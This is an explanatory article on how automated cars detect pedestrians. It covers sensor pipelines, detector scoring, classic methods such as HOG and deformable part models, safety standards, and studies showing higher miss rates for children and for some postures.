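# How pose, occlusion, lighting and motion change what an automated car sees of a pedestrian

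## What does an automated car have to do to perceive a pedestrian?

Pedestrian perception is the task of finding people on or near a road in the data from a vehicle's sensors, locating them in space and estimating where they will go next. Driver assistance systems and automated driving systems both depend on it. A driver assistance system, such as automatic emergency braking, steers or brakes while a human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within stated conditions. Pop and Roman (2026), in *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, cite the World Health Organization's figure of 1.19 million road deaths in 2021, of which pedestrians made up 23%.

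Driver assistance systems and robotaxis need different things from similar software. According to *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a large set of labelled street images from 31 European cities, a driver assistance system can get by with finding about 90% of pedestrians if it almost never brakes unnecessarily. The driver is there to watch for the other 10%, but a robotaxi has no driver.

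### From sensor to brake

An adult, 1.7 m tall, steps off the kerb 80 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The car will reach her in a little under six seconds. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which sensor data pass through detection, tracking and prediction, and the result goes to planning and control.

An automated car first has to measure the scene. A camera focuses light onto a chip and records colour and brightness at each pixel, typically 20 to 60 times a second. A single camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it (Viktor and Kiss, 2026, *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*). A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A pulse that hits the woman at 80 m returns in about half a millionth of a second. A radar sends out radio waves.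 *Experimental Evaluation of Radar Sensor Mounting Height on Vehicle Active Safety Systems* describes one radar detection as a distance, an angle and a speed towards or away from the car. One object can produce several detections. The pixels, points and radar detections are not labelled as belonging to a pedestrian.

An automated car finds objects in its sensor data with a detector, software that reports each object's location and class with a confidence score. The detector marks each object with a bounding box, which is a rectangle in an image or a cuboid in three dimensions. Some detectors first propose regions that might hold something and then classify each region as pedestrian, cyclist, background and so on. Others locate and classify objects in a single pass.

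Tracking software works out whether the box in one image contains the same woman as the box in the previous image. It links her detections over time into a record called a track, which gives her speed and heading. Trackers often use a Kalman filter, which extrapolates her position from her past motion and then corrects that estimate with the new detection. Prediction software then extends the track a few seconds into the future. Older methods project her current motion with a fixed formula, while most current methods learn from recorded trajectories and can take account of the road layout and other people nearby.

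Planning software then compares her predicted path with the car's own and selects a trajectory, and control software converts the trajectory into brake pressure. From 50 km/h, a hard stop at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes about 14 m. If the detector first reports the woman at 20 m, only 6 m, or less than half a second, remain for all the other steps together, including the delay in the brakes.

If the detector never reports a pedestrian, the later stages can't track her or predict her path, and the planner won't brake for her. Stratil and colleagues give this as one reason why researchers have begun to merge the stages, as have companies. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the American robotaxi operator Waymo, describes the industry's early habit of building one module to detect pedestrians and another to track cars, and Waymo's own move to fewer, larger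 models. One part of Waymo's current model fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), and the model still outputs explicit objects that other software can check. A separate layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

Some designs go further and map sensor data straight to a driving plan, without first listing objects. Stratil and colleagues note that these designs are hard to verify because nobody can directly check whether the system detected a pedestrian. Every design still needs some part that responds differently to a person in the road than to an empty road. Merging the stages doesn't make a pedestrian easier to recognise when the data about them are poor.

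### One person, many sets of data

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, describe perception as a triangle whose corners are the real scene, the sensor data and the concept "pedestrian". They define a pedestrian roughly as a person on the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. This definition describes what the person is doing there and doesn't mention pixels or laser points. Whether anyone could define a pedestrian in those terms is a hard question.

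The difficulty begins when a sensor turns the scene into data, because the data depend jointly on the person, their posture, the viewpoint, anything in between, the light, the motion and the sensor itself. A change in any of these changes the data, even when the pedestrian is the same person. The effects also depend on one another. For example, a dark coat reduces contrast only a little against a pale wall, but a great deal against a hedge at dusk.

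Distance is the easiest of these effects to calculate. For a simple camera,

$$h = \frac{f H}{Z}$$

where $h$ is the person's height in the image in pixels, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $H$ the real height and $Z$ the distance. An image 1,920 pixels wide that spans a 60-degree view has a focal length of $960 / \tan 30° \approx 1{,}663$ pixels. The last column of the table gives the time until a car at 50 km/h covers the distance.

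| Distance | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1 m | Time away at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 141 pixels | 83 pixels | 1.4 s |
| 40 m | 71 pixels | 42 pixels | 2.9 s |
| 80 m | 35 pixels | 21 pixels | 5.8 s |

So as a pedestrian gets closer and fills more pixels, the car has less time to react. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues made the same calculation in *Pedestrian Detection* in 2009 for a camera of 640 by 480 pixels. At 55 km/h, a 1.8 m person who filled 80 pixels was 1.5 seconds away, and one who filled 30 pixels was 4 seconds away. They concluded that a useful detector had to work between those two sizes, where most detectors of the day did badly. Better cameras allow more time. With the camera in the table, the same person fills 30 pixels at about 100 m, which is 6.5 seconds away at the same speed.

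The formula also shows how different objects can produce similar data. A figure 35 pixels tall may be an adult at 80 m or a 1 m child at 47 m, and the car would reach the child more than two seconds sooner. Height in the image can't distinguish the two, but a lidar return or the point where the feet meet the road might.

A detector may also mistake something else for a person. When Braun and colleagues examined the false alarms of their best detector, they found clothes, posters of people and reflections in shop windows among the main causes. Waymo (2021) describes a similar problem with stop signs, where the camera image may come from a reflection in a storefront or an advertisement on the back of a bus, and lidar helps to tell the difference. Many times a second, a detector has to infer which object produced its data, even though one person can produce many different data sets and several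 objects can produce the same one.

### Broken, dirty, or working

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian for different reasons, which need different remedies. A sensor may be broken because a cable has come loose or a lidar has stopped sending pulses. Self-checks can catch much of this, because the output is missing or implausible. Mud, raindrops or ice may also cover a working sensor. Waymo (2026) fits its cameras with cleaning systems, and says that lidar and radar let the car keep perceiving its surroundings when a camera's view is limited.

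The data a car's sensors collect about a pedestrian can change even when every sensor is clean and working, for example when the person bends down to tie a shoe or walks out of sunlight into the shade of a bridge. Perceptual variability is the spread of sensor data that one object, or one kind of object, can produce while the sensors work correctly.

Car makers have separate safety standards for faults and for the limits of fault-free systems. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software depart from their intended behaviour. It is based on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published to fill that gap, covers harm from systems in which nothing has broken. Its central term is functional insufficiency, which means either an incomplete specification, such as one that leaves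 out an uncommon road sign, or limited performance, such as a sensor range that is too short. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light.

The standard includes a model of how harm comes about, which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies to neural networks. For example, a detector might recognise crouching people poorly because its training images included very few of them. This weakness is the functional insufficiency, and it may do no harm for years. Then someone crouches on a crossing, which is the triggering condition. The detector misses the person, which is an output insufficiency, and the car fails to slow, which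 is the hazardous behaviour. Even then, a lidar return might still cause the car to brake.

Dirt on a sensor is harder to assign to one of the two standards. ISO 21448 mentions that a sensor blocked by ice can lead to hazardous behaviour and requires a response, and it lists the effects of weather under both standards. A clean, working sensor facing a changed scene clearly falls under ISO 21448.

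### How researchers score a detector

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a detector attaches to each box. Engineers set a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian the detector does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported pedestrian who isn't there.

Counting either requires a rule for when a reported box matches a real person. The usual rule compares the reported box with one drawn by a human annotator, and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The boxes match if the ratio exceeds 0.5. This is more lenient than it sounds, because a box of exactly the right size can sit almost a third of its width to one side and still pass. For the woman at 80 m, though, who is perhaps 14 pixels wide, that is less than five pixels.

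Suppose 100 test images contain 200 pedestrians, and a detector with its threshold at 0.8 reports 150 of them, along with 2 false alarms. Its miss rate is 25%, at 0.02 false alarms per image. At a threshold of 0.3, the same detector reports 186 pedestrians and 40 false alarms, so the miss rate falls to 7% and the false alarms rise to 0.4 per image. A half-hidden person and a coat on a rack may both score 0.4, and at the lower threshold the detector reports both as pedestrians. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a detector has to score people and coats further apart.

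Because any single threshold is a choice, researchers compare detectors over a range of them. TU Delft, the Dutch university that hosts the EuroCity Persons benchmark, sets out the standard measure, the log-average miss rate. It takes nine permitted levels of false alarms, from 0.01 to 1 per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, finds the miss rate $m_i$ at each, and averages the logarithms:

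$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \ln m_i\right)$$

This is a geometric mean, so miss rates of 20% and 5% average to 10% rather than 12.5%. Lower scores are better, and the lowest on the university's leaderboard for reasonably large and visible pedestrians is 4.2%.

The score allows a lot of false alarms for a car. The EuroCity Persons camera took 20 images a second, and at that rate even the strictest of the nine levels permits a false box every five seconds. A tracker can discard a false box that appears in only one image, but a box around a poster at a bus stop may persist from image to image. The score also ignores where people are, so someone far off on the pavement counts as much as someone right in front of the car.

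The scoring by Braun and colleagues leaves out people who were sitting, lying down or behind glass. Their "reasonable" subset, the source of most headline figures, also leaves out anyone 40 pixels tall or less and anyone at least 40% hidden. With the camera in the table, a child 1 m tall drops out of that subset at about 42 m, a distance a car covers in three seconds at 50 km/h.

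## Can a fixed description pick out every pedestrian?

A fixed description is a rule, template or list of features that engineers set in advance to pick out every pedestrian and nothing else. If a good one existed, engineers could write it into a requirement and check a detector against it. Researchers spent more than a decade building detectors around such descriptions. Later detectors tolerated more variation than early ones but still missed many pedestrians.

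### Outlines

A person's shape is an obvious description to try first. Gavrila's *Pedestrian Detection from a Moving Vehicle* describes a prototype that DaimlerChrysler was testing in a car in 2000. The prototype compared the edges in a camera image with about 1,250 pedestrian outlines and their mirror images.

The software first finds edges, which are places where brightness changes sharply. It then makes a second image in which the value of each pixel is the distance to the nearest edge. To test an outline at some position, it lays the outline over this second image and averages the values underneath:

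$$D(T, I) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} d_I(t)$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of points in the outline $T$, and $d_I(t)$ is the distance from point $t$ to the nearest edge in the image $I$. The outline matches if $D$ is below a threshold.

Suppose an outline has 100 points. Eighty of them lie 1 pixel from an edge, and the 20 that trace a leg lie 10 pixels away because the pedestrian's leg has swung forward. The average distance is 2.8 pixels, which passes at a threshold of 3.1, a value taken from Gavrila's statistics. If the leg points lie 15 pixels away, the average is 3.8 and the match fails unless another outline in the library has its leg in the right place, which is why the library had to be so large.

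Trying every outline at every position would have been far too slow. Gavrila grouped similar outlines into a tree and first compared the image with one representative of each group, which made matching about a thousand times faster. The pedestrian software on its own still processed only about one image a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time.

In 900 images where little hid the pedestrians, matching outlines alone detected 60 to 90% of them, with a handful of false detections per image. A second classifier, based on pixel brightness, removed about 90% of the false detections but also 15% of the correct ones, leaving roughly 51 to 77% of the pedestrians detected. Results varied considerably with contrast, and Gavrila expected them to vary more once the images included partly hidden people and night scenes.

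The distance measure can also match things that aren't pedestrians. It tests only whether each point of the outline lies near some edge, so a bush, which has edges everywhere, can match almost any outline. Gavrila's system also compared the directions of the edges, which helps prevent false matches.

### Gradients

A template could store brightness instead of an outline, but it would fail when the contrast between figure and background is reversed. Suppose three pixels in a row across a light figure on a dark background have the values (0, 1, 0). For a dark figure on a light background, the values are (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the mean from each pattern gives (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). These are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. A brightness template made from the first figure would therefore not match the second, although both have the same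 shape and position.

The change in brightness from each pixel to the next is more useful. It is +1 then −1 for the light figure, and −1 then +1 for the dark one. Without the signs, both figures give (1, 1).

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs built a detector on unsigned gradients in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). It works on a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high:

1. At each pixel, the software compares the neighbours to the left and right, and those above and below. The two differences give the strength and direction of the change in brightness.
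2. It drops the sign, so directions run from 0 to 180 degrees, and sorts them into nine bins of 20 degrees.
3. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 across and 16 down, and adds up the gradient strengths in each bin. Each cell now has nine numbers.
4. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two, 7 across and 15 down, and scales the 36 numbers in each block to a common length. The 105 blocks give 3,780 numbers in all.
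5. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the software reports a person.

The weights come from training on windows with and without people. In use, the software slides the window over the whole image at many scales.

The method tolerates many changes in lighting. If the light changes every pixel value from $I$ to $aI + c$, taking differences removes $c$, and scaling the blocks removes $a$. Because the software drops the sign of the differences, $a$ can be negative, as it is when light and dark swap. The cells also tolerate an edge moving a few pixels, and the bins tolerate a limb tilting a little.

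A bigger change of shape has a different effect. The table shows a strip of nine pixels, where each cell holds the sum of two neighbouring gradients.

| Figure | Brightness | Unsigned gradients | Cell totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 1 pixel wide | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Dark, 1 pixel wide | 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Light, 3 pixels wide | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
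| Light, 5 pixels wide | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 |

When the figure widens from one pixel to three, its edges stay in the same cells, so the change doesn't affect the description. At five pixels, as if the person had opened a wide coat, the edges move into different cells and the correlation with the narrow figure falls to −1 again.

Training could find weights that accept both the narrow figure, (0, 1, 1, 0), and the wide one, (1, 0, 0, 1), but those weights would also accept a pattern that might come from a lamp post. The two figures add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), in which both edges lie on one side, as they might for a lamp post. Because the classifier computes a weighted sum, the two figures have the same combined score as the two lamp posts. If both figures score above the threshold, at least one lamp post must as well. With 3,780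 numbers, training has many more weights to adjust, but constraints of this kind remain.

Small figures are also a problem. A person in one of Dalal and Triggs's windows is about 96 pixels tall. With the camera from the earlier distance table, a 1.7 m adult appears that tall at 29 m. At 80 m the same adult is only 35 pixels tall, so the software has to enlarge the image nearly threefold, and each cell then covers about three original pixels in each direction. Dollár and colleagues later tested sixteen detectors on six data sets and called detection "disappointing" at low resolution and for partly hidden pedestrians.

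### Parts on springs

When a person takes a step, the legs move a long way but still look much like legs. In 2010, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, used this idea to loosen the gradient template. Their deformable part model has a coarse template for the whole body, which they call the root, and several smaller templates for parts of it, at twice the resolution. Each part has an ideal position relative to the root. It can move away from that position, but it pays a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, as if a spring held it in place. With eight parts, the score for a root at position $p_0$ is

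$$\text{score}(p_0) = R_0(p_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \max_{p_i}\left[R_i(p_i) - c_i(p_i, p_0)\right] + b$$

where $R_i$ measures how well template $i$ matches the image at a position, $c_i$ is the spring penalty and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the template for a foot scores 0.2 at its ideal position and 1.0 four steps away, with a penalty of 0.03 times the square of the distance. Moving costs 0.48 and leaves 0.52, so the part moves. If the foot is six steps away, moving costs 1.08, and the part stays where it is and adds little to the score.

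The training images had only a box around each person, with no labels for feet or heads. The software learned from these images which parts to use and where they were.

One such model was still not enough, so the researchers combined several and used whichever matched best. A later paper, *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013), compared the average precision of different versions on people in PASCAL 2007, a benchmark of real-world photographs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms.

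| Version | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| One whole-body template | 0.12 |
| Three whole-body templates | 0.30 |
| Three templates, with parts | 0.36 |
| Three templates, with parts, facing left or right | 0.42 |

The largest gain came from using three templates instead of one, before any parts were added. Many people in these photographs are cut off at different heights, for example by a desk, and a template of a whole figure can't be stretched to match half of one. The description had therefore become a list of alternatives, and it was unclear how long that list would have to be.

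How well a fixed description picks out pedestrians depends heavily on which people are in the pictures. The 2010 system scored 0.869 on INRIA, the set of images that Dalal and Triggs had used, but 0.362 for people on PASCAL 2007. The models differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The researchers also accepted that a flat model with movable parts works badly under extreme changes of viewpoint.

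Omran, Hosang and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?*, reviewed more than 40 detectors and doubted that detectors needed to model body parts separately, except perhaps to find partly hidden pedestrians. Single templates with richer features consistently did better. The choice of training images mattered most. One detector's log-average miss rate on Caltech-USA, a set of street images filmed from a car, was 50% after training on the INRIA images and 35% after training on Caltech-USA's own images, with no change to its design. They also tested several detectors on their own training images, and none found every pedestrian without false alarms, because their descriptions were too simple to fit even the examples they came from.

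### An owner's manual

Car makers face a related problem when they must tell drivers what a system can't do. CarAdvice's *AEB*, an article on automatic emergency braking, reproduces from a Toyota owner's manual a list of pedestrians the system might not detect. The system uses a radar behind the badge and a camera behind the windscreen.

The list has twelve entries. Four concern the body and what covers it: people under 1 m or over 2 m tall, people bending or squatting, people in oversized clothes such as a raincoat, and people partly hidden by luggage or an umbrella. Five concern light and background: people in the dark, people in white who look extremely bright, people whose clothes nearly match their surroundings, people near walls or fences, and people standing on metal such as a manhole cover. The other three are tightly packed groups, people who walk fast or suddenly change speed, and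 people who step out from behind a vehicle or another large object.

The height limits alone leave out most children under about three and a half. Other entries have no clear limits because the list doesn't define "oversized" or "near", so a driver can't tell from it whether the car will brake for a man in a loose coat a metre from a fence. The conditions can also occur together, and twelve yes-or-no conditions allow 4,096 combinations. Some of these can't happen, but the rest are too many to describe one by one.

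Toyota's list is a warning and gives no miss rates. It may well include cases that the system usually detects, since a carmaker has good reason to warn too much. According to CarAdvice, most brands publish similar lists.

### Why a complete specification may be impossible

Perhaps nobody had yet found the right description. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that there may not be one. Their argument has four steps:

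1. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, rests on the assumption that developers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check the component against that specification.
2. A car that drives among people has to recognise the categories that people use, and "pedestrian" is one of them.
3. Rules can specify such categories only in part. Examples are needed too.
4. So it may be impossible, even in principle, to specify completely how to recognise a pedestrian.

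They conclude that functions of this kind may actually require machine learning, and that the standard should stop demanding a complete specification for them.

The point about the standard comes from *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and other engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch. Their example is the goal of preventing unintended emergency braking. Developers have to turn this goal into requirements, then a design and finally code, checking each step against the one before. They might start by requiring that the car must not brake if it has detected no obstacle. But they can't then define an obstacle in terms of sensor data, because all they have is sample recordings with the right answers attached. Even thousands of hours of driving contain only a very small share of possible situations.

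Simpler systems also rely on imperfect rules. An airbag system uses a certain acceleration as the sign of an accident, and Spanfelner and colleagues cite a German court case in which a pothole produced that acceleration and the airbag went off, causing an accident. But engineers know this rule before they build the airbag, so they can estimate where it will fail. With a trained detector, the rule doesn't exist until training has finished. Testing each part of the software shows only that the general-purpose code works, not that the car will brake at the right times.

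Spanfelner and colleagues, writing about vehicles rather than pedestrians, argue that a complete model would have to match every possible scene with its radar reflections, and there are infinitely many scenes. Their argument doesn't depend on "car" being a vague concept. For example, drinks cans and gully covers can look like cars to a radar that doesn't measure height.

Salay and colleagues support their separate claim about human categories with a 2006 article by the psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Roger Ratcliff, on whether people sort things by rules or by comparing them with remembered examples. Ludwig Wittgenstein had explored the idea earlier, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He looked for something common to all board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests, and found only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn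 Mervis tested the idea in *Family Resemblances* (1975) by asking people to list the attributes of 20 items in each of six categories, such as furniture and vehicles. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 items in a category, and people rated the items that shared the most attributes with the others as the best examples.

Everyday categories may have definitions even though people rate some members as better examples than others. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. Wittgenstein himself allowed that people can draw a sharp boundary around a concept for a special purpose. Traffic law does this for pedestrians, and so does Czarnecki and Salay's definition, which excludes anyone who is riding. A committee could settle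 awkward cases, such as a child on a toy scooter.

A definition in words isn't enough for a computer to identify which pixels show a person. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) propose the rule that an object is very probably a pedestrian if it stands upright and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. They point out that someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm and someone whose head is hidden all fail this test. The rule is easy to write in formal logic, with symbols for "leg", "arm" and "connected", but a program can't check it without a description of a leg in pixels, and legs vary in much the same way as pedestrians do. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

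The argument is much more convincing about sensor data than about the word "pedestrian". Even if everyone agreed on who counts as a pedestrian, nobody could list all the images of pedestrians that a car might record. This matters for safety work because, by Salay and Czarnecki's weighted count, only about half of the checking and testing methods in ISO 26262 still apply when there is no specification.

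### The nine-foot rule

Some rules are useful even though they don't define a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.74 m) tall, so software can reject any taller detection as a false alarm. This rule would remove a detection on the side of a building, but not one of a postbox or any other object under nine feet.

The limit in the 2018 report is eight feet, or 2.44 m. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 m tall, so he would have passed the earlier nine-foot limit but failed this one. Someone on stilts could fail both. These cases are very rare, and measurement errors are probably a bigger problem. The software has to estimate a pedestrian's distance before it can calculate his height from a camera image. If it places a 1.9 m man at 52 m when he is at 40 m, it will calculate his height as 2.47 m and discard him under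 the eight-foot rule. The nine-foot rule would discard him only if the software placed him beyond 57 m. A lower limit removes more false alarms, but it also means that a smaller error can remove a real person.

Salay and Czarnecki also use the rule the other way round: if a trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car can treat the object as a pedestrian as long as it is under eight feet tall. Most mistakes then make the car unnecessarily cautious, which is usually safer than ignoring someone. Rules like this can form part of a requirement without fully defining a pedestrian, but another method still has to do most of the recognition.

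### What does learning change?

Automated cars now usually recognize pedestrians with a trained neural network. The network's training images can't replace the missing specification, because a specification also applies to cases that nobody has seen yet, while a training set gives the right answers only for the images in it. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a few points that lie close to a straight line. A program fits a line to them very well, but the points come from a sine wave, so the line is badly wrong elsewhere.

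If images were small enough, labelled examples could cover every possible one. A strip of nine black or white pixels has 512 possible patterns, which one person could label in an afternoon. For a window of 64 by 128 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible patterns is 19,729 digits long. Almost all of them are noise, but separating out those that show a pedestrian requires solving the original problem of recognising pedestrians.

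A description can be both fixed and learned. Gavrila's outlines came from examples of real pedestrians. Dalal and Triggs chose by hand which 3,780 numbers to compute, but training set the weights. In deformable part models, training also chose the parts. A modern network learns even the features from the pixels. Unless its developers let it keep learning on the road, its weights stay the same after training, which makes it a fixed rule for turning sensor data into scores, like the older detectors but with far more numbers.

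So "unspecifiable" can't mean that no fixed rule could recognise pedestrians well. Some fixed rule might, and how close current networks come has to be measured. But nobody can write such a rule down in advance, or read through a trained network and confirm that it has the right one.

Learning does change where the description comes from and how complicated it can be. Engineers no longer have to think of every posture and garment, because training can adjust millions of weights to fit variations that nobody has named. Exceptions are also easier to handle. If a detector misses people in rain ponchos, its developers can collect pictures of people wearing them and retrain it, without working out how a poncho changes the image gradients. But somebody has to notice the misses first, and the detector will keep making the same mistake until a retrained version reaches the car.

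## How much do pose, body size and clothing change what a detector finds?

A human body is a set of fairly rigid parts joined at the neck, shoulders, elbows, hips and knees, so its outline, unlike a parked car's, changes whenever a joint moves. Walking swings the legs apart and together, bending folds the body at the hips, crouching brings the knees up in front of the chest, and falling turns the whole outline on its side. If each shoulder, elbow, hip and knee had only three positions, a body would have 6,561 postures, and seeing each from twelve directions would give nearly 79,000 outlines. Body size, clothing and anything the person carries or pushes also change each outline.

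Many of these outlines look alike, so a detector doesn't have to learn each one separately. But most pedestrians in street images are upright adults, and detectors do worse on some people who look different.

### When a short outline looks like a distant one

With the camera from the earlier distance table, an adult standing 20 m away is 141 pixels tall and about 42 wide. If she lies on the road with her feet towards the car, she is about 0.3 m high, or 25 pixels. A camera 1.4 m above the road also views her from slightly above, so the length of her body adds about seven pixels. Her outline, which was more than three times as tall as it was wide, is now wider than it is tall. If she lies across the road instead, her outline is 141 pixels wide and 25 high.

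Software that estimates distance from height rearranges the camera formula to $Z = fH/h$ and needs an assumed value for the real height $H$. The last column of the table uses 1.7 m for everyone.

| Person at 20 m | Real height | Height in image | Inferred distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing | 1.7 m | 141 pixels | 20 m |
| Adult in a wheelchair | 1.3 m | 108 pixels | 26 m |
| Child standing | 1.0 m | 83 pixels | 34 m |
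| Adult crouching | 0.9 m | 75 pixels | 38 m |
| Adult lying end-on | 0.3 m | 25 pixels | 113 m |

At 50 km/h the car would reach the woman lying down in 1.4 seconds, but the software would estimate eight seconds. Its distance estimate stays 5.7 times too large however close the car gets, so she would seem to approach at 283 km/h. Software that compares this speed with the car's own could detect the error.

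A better method of estimating distance uses the point where the person touches the road. On a flat road, a point 20 m from a camera 1.4 m high appears 116 pixels below the horizon, whatever the person's posture. If the front of the car dips by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate becomes 23 m, which is still much closer to the true distance than 113 m.

Some designs use people's typical height to improve detection. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024), for example, uses perspective and mean height to refine a detector's results. This can help with standing adults, but a rule that rejects boxes far too short for their place in the image will also reject someone lying down.

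### Legs, arms and viewing direction

Even small changes in posture measurably change what a detector finds. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity Persons street images, all more than 60 pixels tall. Five were designed for pedestrians. Two were general-purpose versions of YOLOv12, a fast single-pass detector, and the eighth was a YOLOv12 with extra training on pedestrians.

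The images came with 17 marked points on each body and the direction the person faced. From these, software assigned three labels, which the researchers spot-checked by eye:

- **Legs:** apart if either knee bends by more than 12 degrees, or if the lines from hip to ankle spread by more than 10 degrees from a crossing point above the ankles. Otherwise the legs are together.
- **Arms:** bent if at least one forearm is folded 90 degrees or more from straight.
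- **View:** front if the person faces within 60 degrees of the car, back if within 60 degrees of directly away, and side for the rest.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The study gives the gaps between groups, and combining those with the size of each group gives these approximate miss rates:

| Posture or view | Share of pedestrians | Average miss rate |
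|---|---|---|
| Legs together | 39% | 26.6% |
| Legs apart or knee bent | 61% | 19.8% |
| Arms straight | 75% | 23.7% |
| At least one arm bent | 25% | 18.8% |
| Side view | 31% | 25.5% |
| Front view | 39% | 22.5% |
| Back view | 30% | 19.2% |

People seen from the side matter most here, because they are often crossing the road.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that all these gaps are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.01. With so many pedestrians, even a gap of half a percentage point for the legs would be significant at that level. The test also treats every pedestrian as independent, although people in the same image share the same light and background. It is more convincing that the gaps for legs, for arms and between side and back views have the same sign for all eight detectors at all four thresholds tested. The gap between front and side views may depend on the detector,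 since at a threshold of 0.25 it is 0.3 points for one general-purpose YOLOv12 and −0.7 for the other.

To measure the size of a gap separately from the number of people, the study uses Cohen's $h$:

$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{m_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{m_2}\right|$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates. On average, $h$ is 0.16 for legs, 0.15 for side against back, 0.12 for arms and 0.07 for front against side. The statistician Jacob Cohen, who devised the measure, called 0.2 a small effect. The averages hide large differences between detectors, though. Having the legs together raised the miss rate by only 1.7 points for Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, but by 12.1 points for the larger YOLOv12.

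Pedestrians' size in the images doesn't explain the gaps, which kept the same direction when the researchers counted only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels. Rarity doesn't explain them well either. Detectors miss people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, although straight arms are three times as common, and the back view is the easiest to detect although it is the least common. However, these frequencies come from the test images, and the detectors learned from other collections. Perhaps a person with legs together and arms straight looks more like a post.

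The labels are also crude. When someone walks towards the camera, their legs hardly look apart in a flat image, so "legs together" includes some people walking straight towards the car. People who are crouching have bent knees, so they are grouped with ordinary walkers. The study therefore can't show how often detectors miss people who are crouching or lying down.

### Children

The gap between children and adults is much larger. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, the day and night sets of EuroCity Persons, and the American set BDD100k. Two annotators labelled people as children or adults and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. BDD100k already had labels for skin tone. The annotators considered only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in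 front of them.

The researchers revised the paper in October 2024 and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In that version, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults. The 20-point gap was almost the same as the 19.7 points in the first version.

In the first version of the paper, detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the latest version, the gap is 0.4 points. Nearly all of the original difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 30 points each. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 points in that first version. The original title therefore no longer fits the overall result, but the finding about children has held up.

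This also agrees with an older study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), which found that all 24 of the leading methods on the Caltech benchmark missed children more often than adults.

There are at least three possible reasons why detectors miss children more often than adults. Children fill fewer pixels at the same distance, they have different proportions (a small child's head is about a fifth of its height, against about an eighth for an adult), and they may be rare in training images. Li and colleagues favour the first reason, because both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. But they didn't compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so this correlation doesn't rule out the other two.

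Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so the researchers checked whether this small number had distorted the result. When they discarded up to 80% of the adults, the gap stayed between 20 and 21 points, which makes a fluke of the test data less likely. But they used the same detectors as before, so they didn't test whether training on more children would help.

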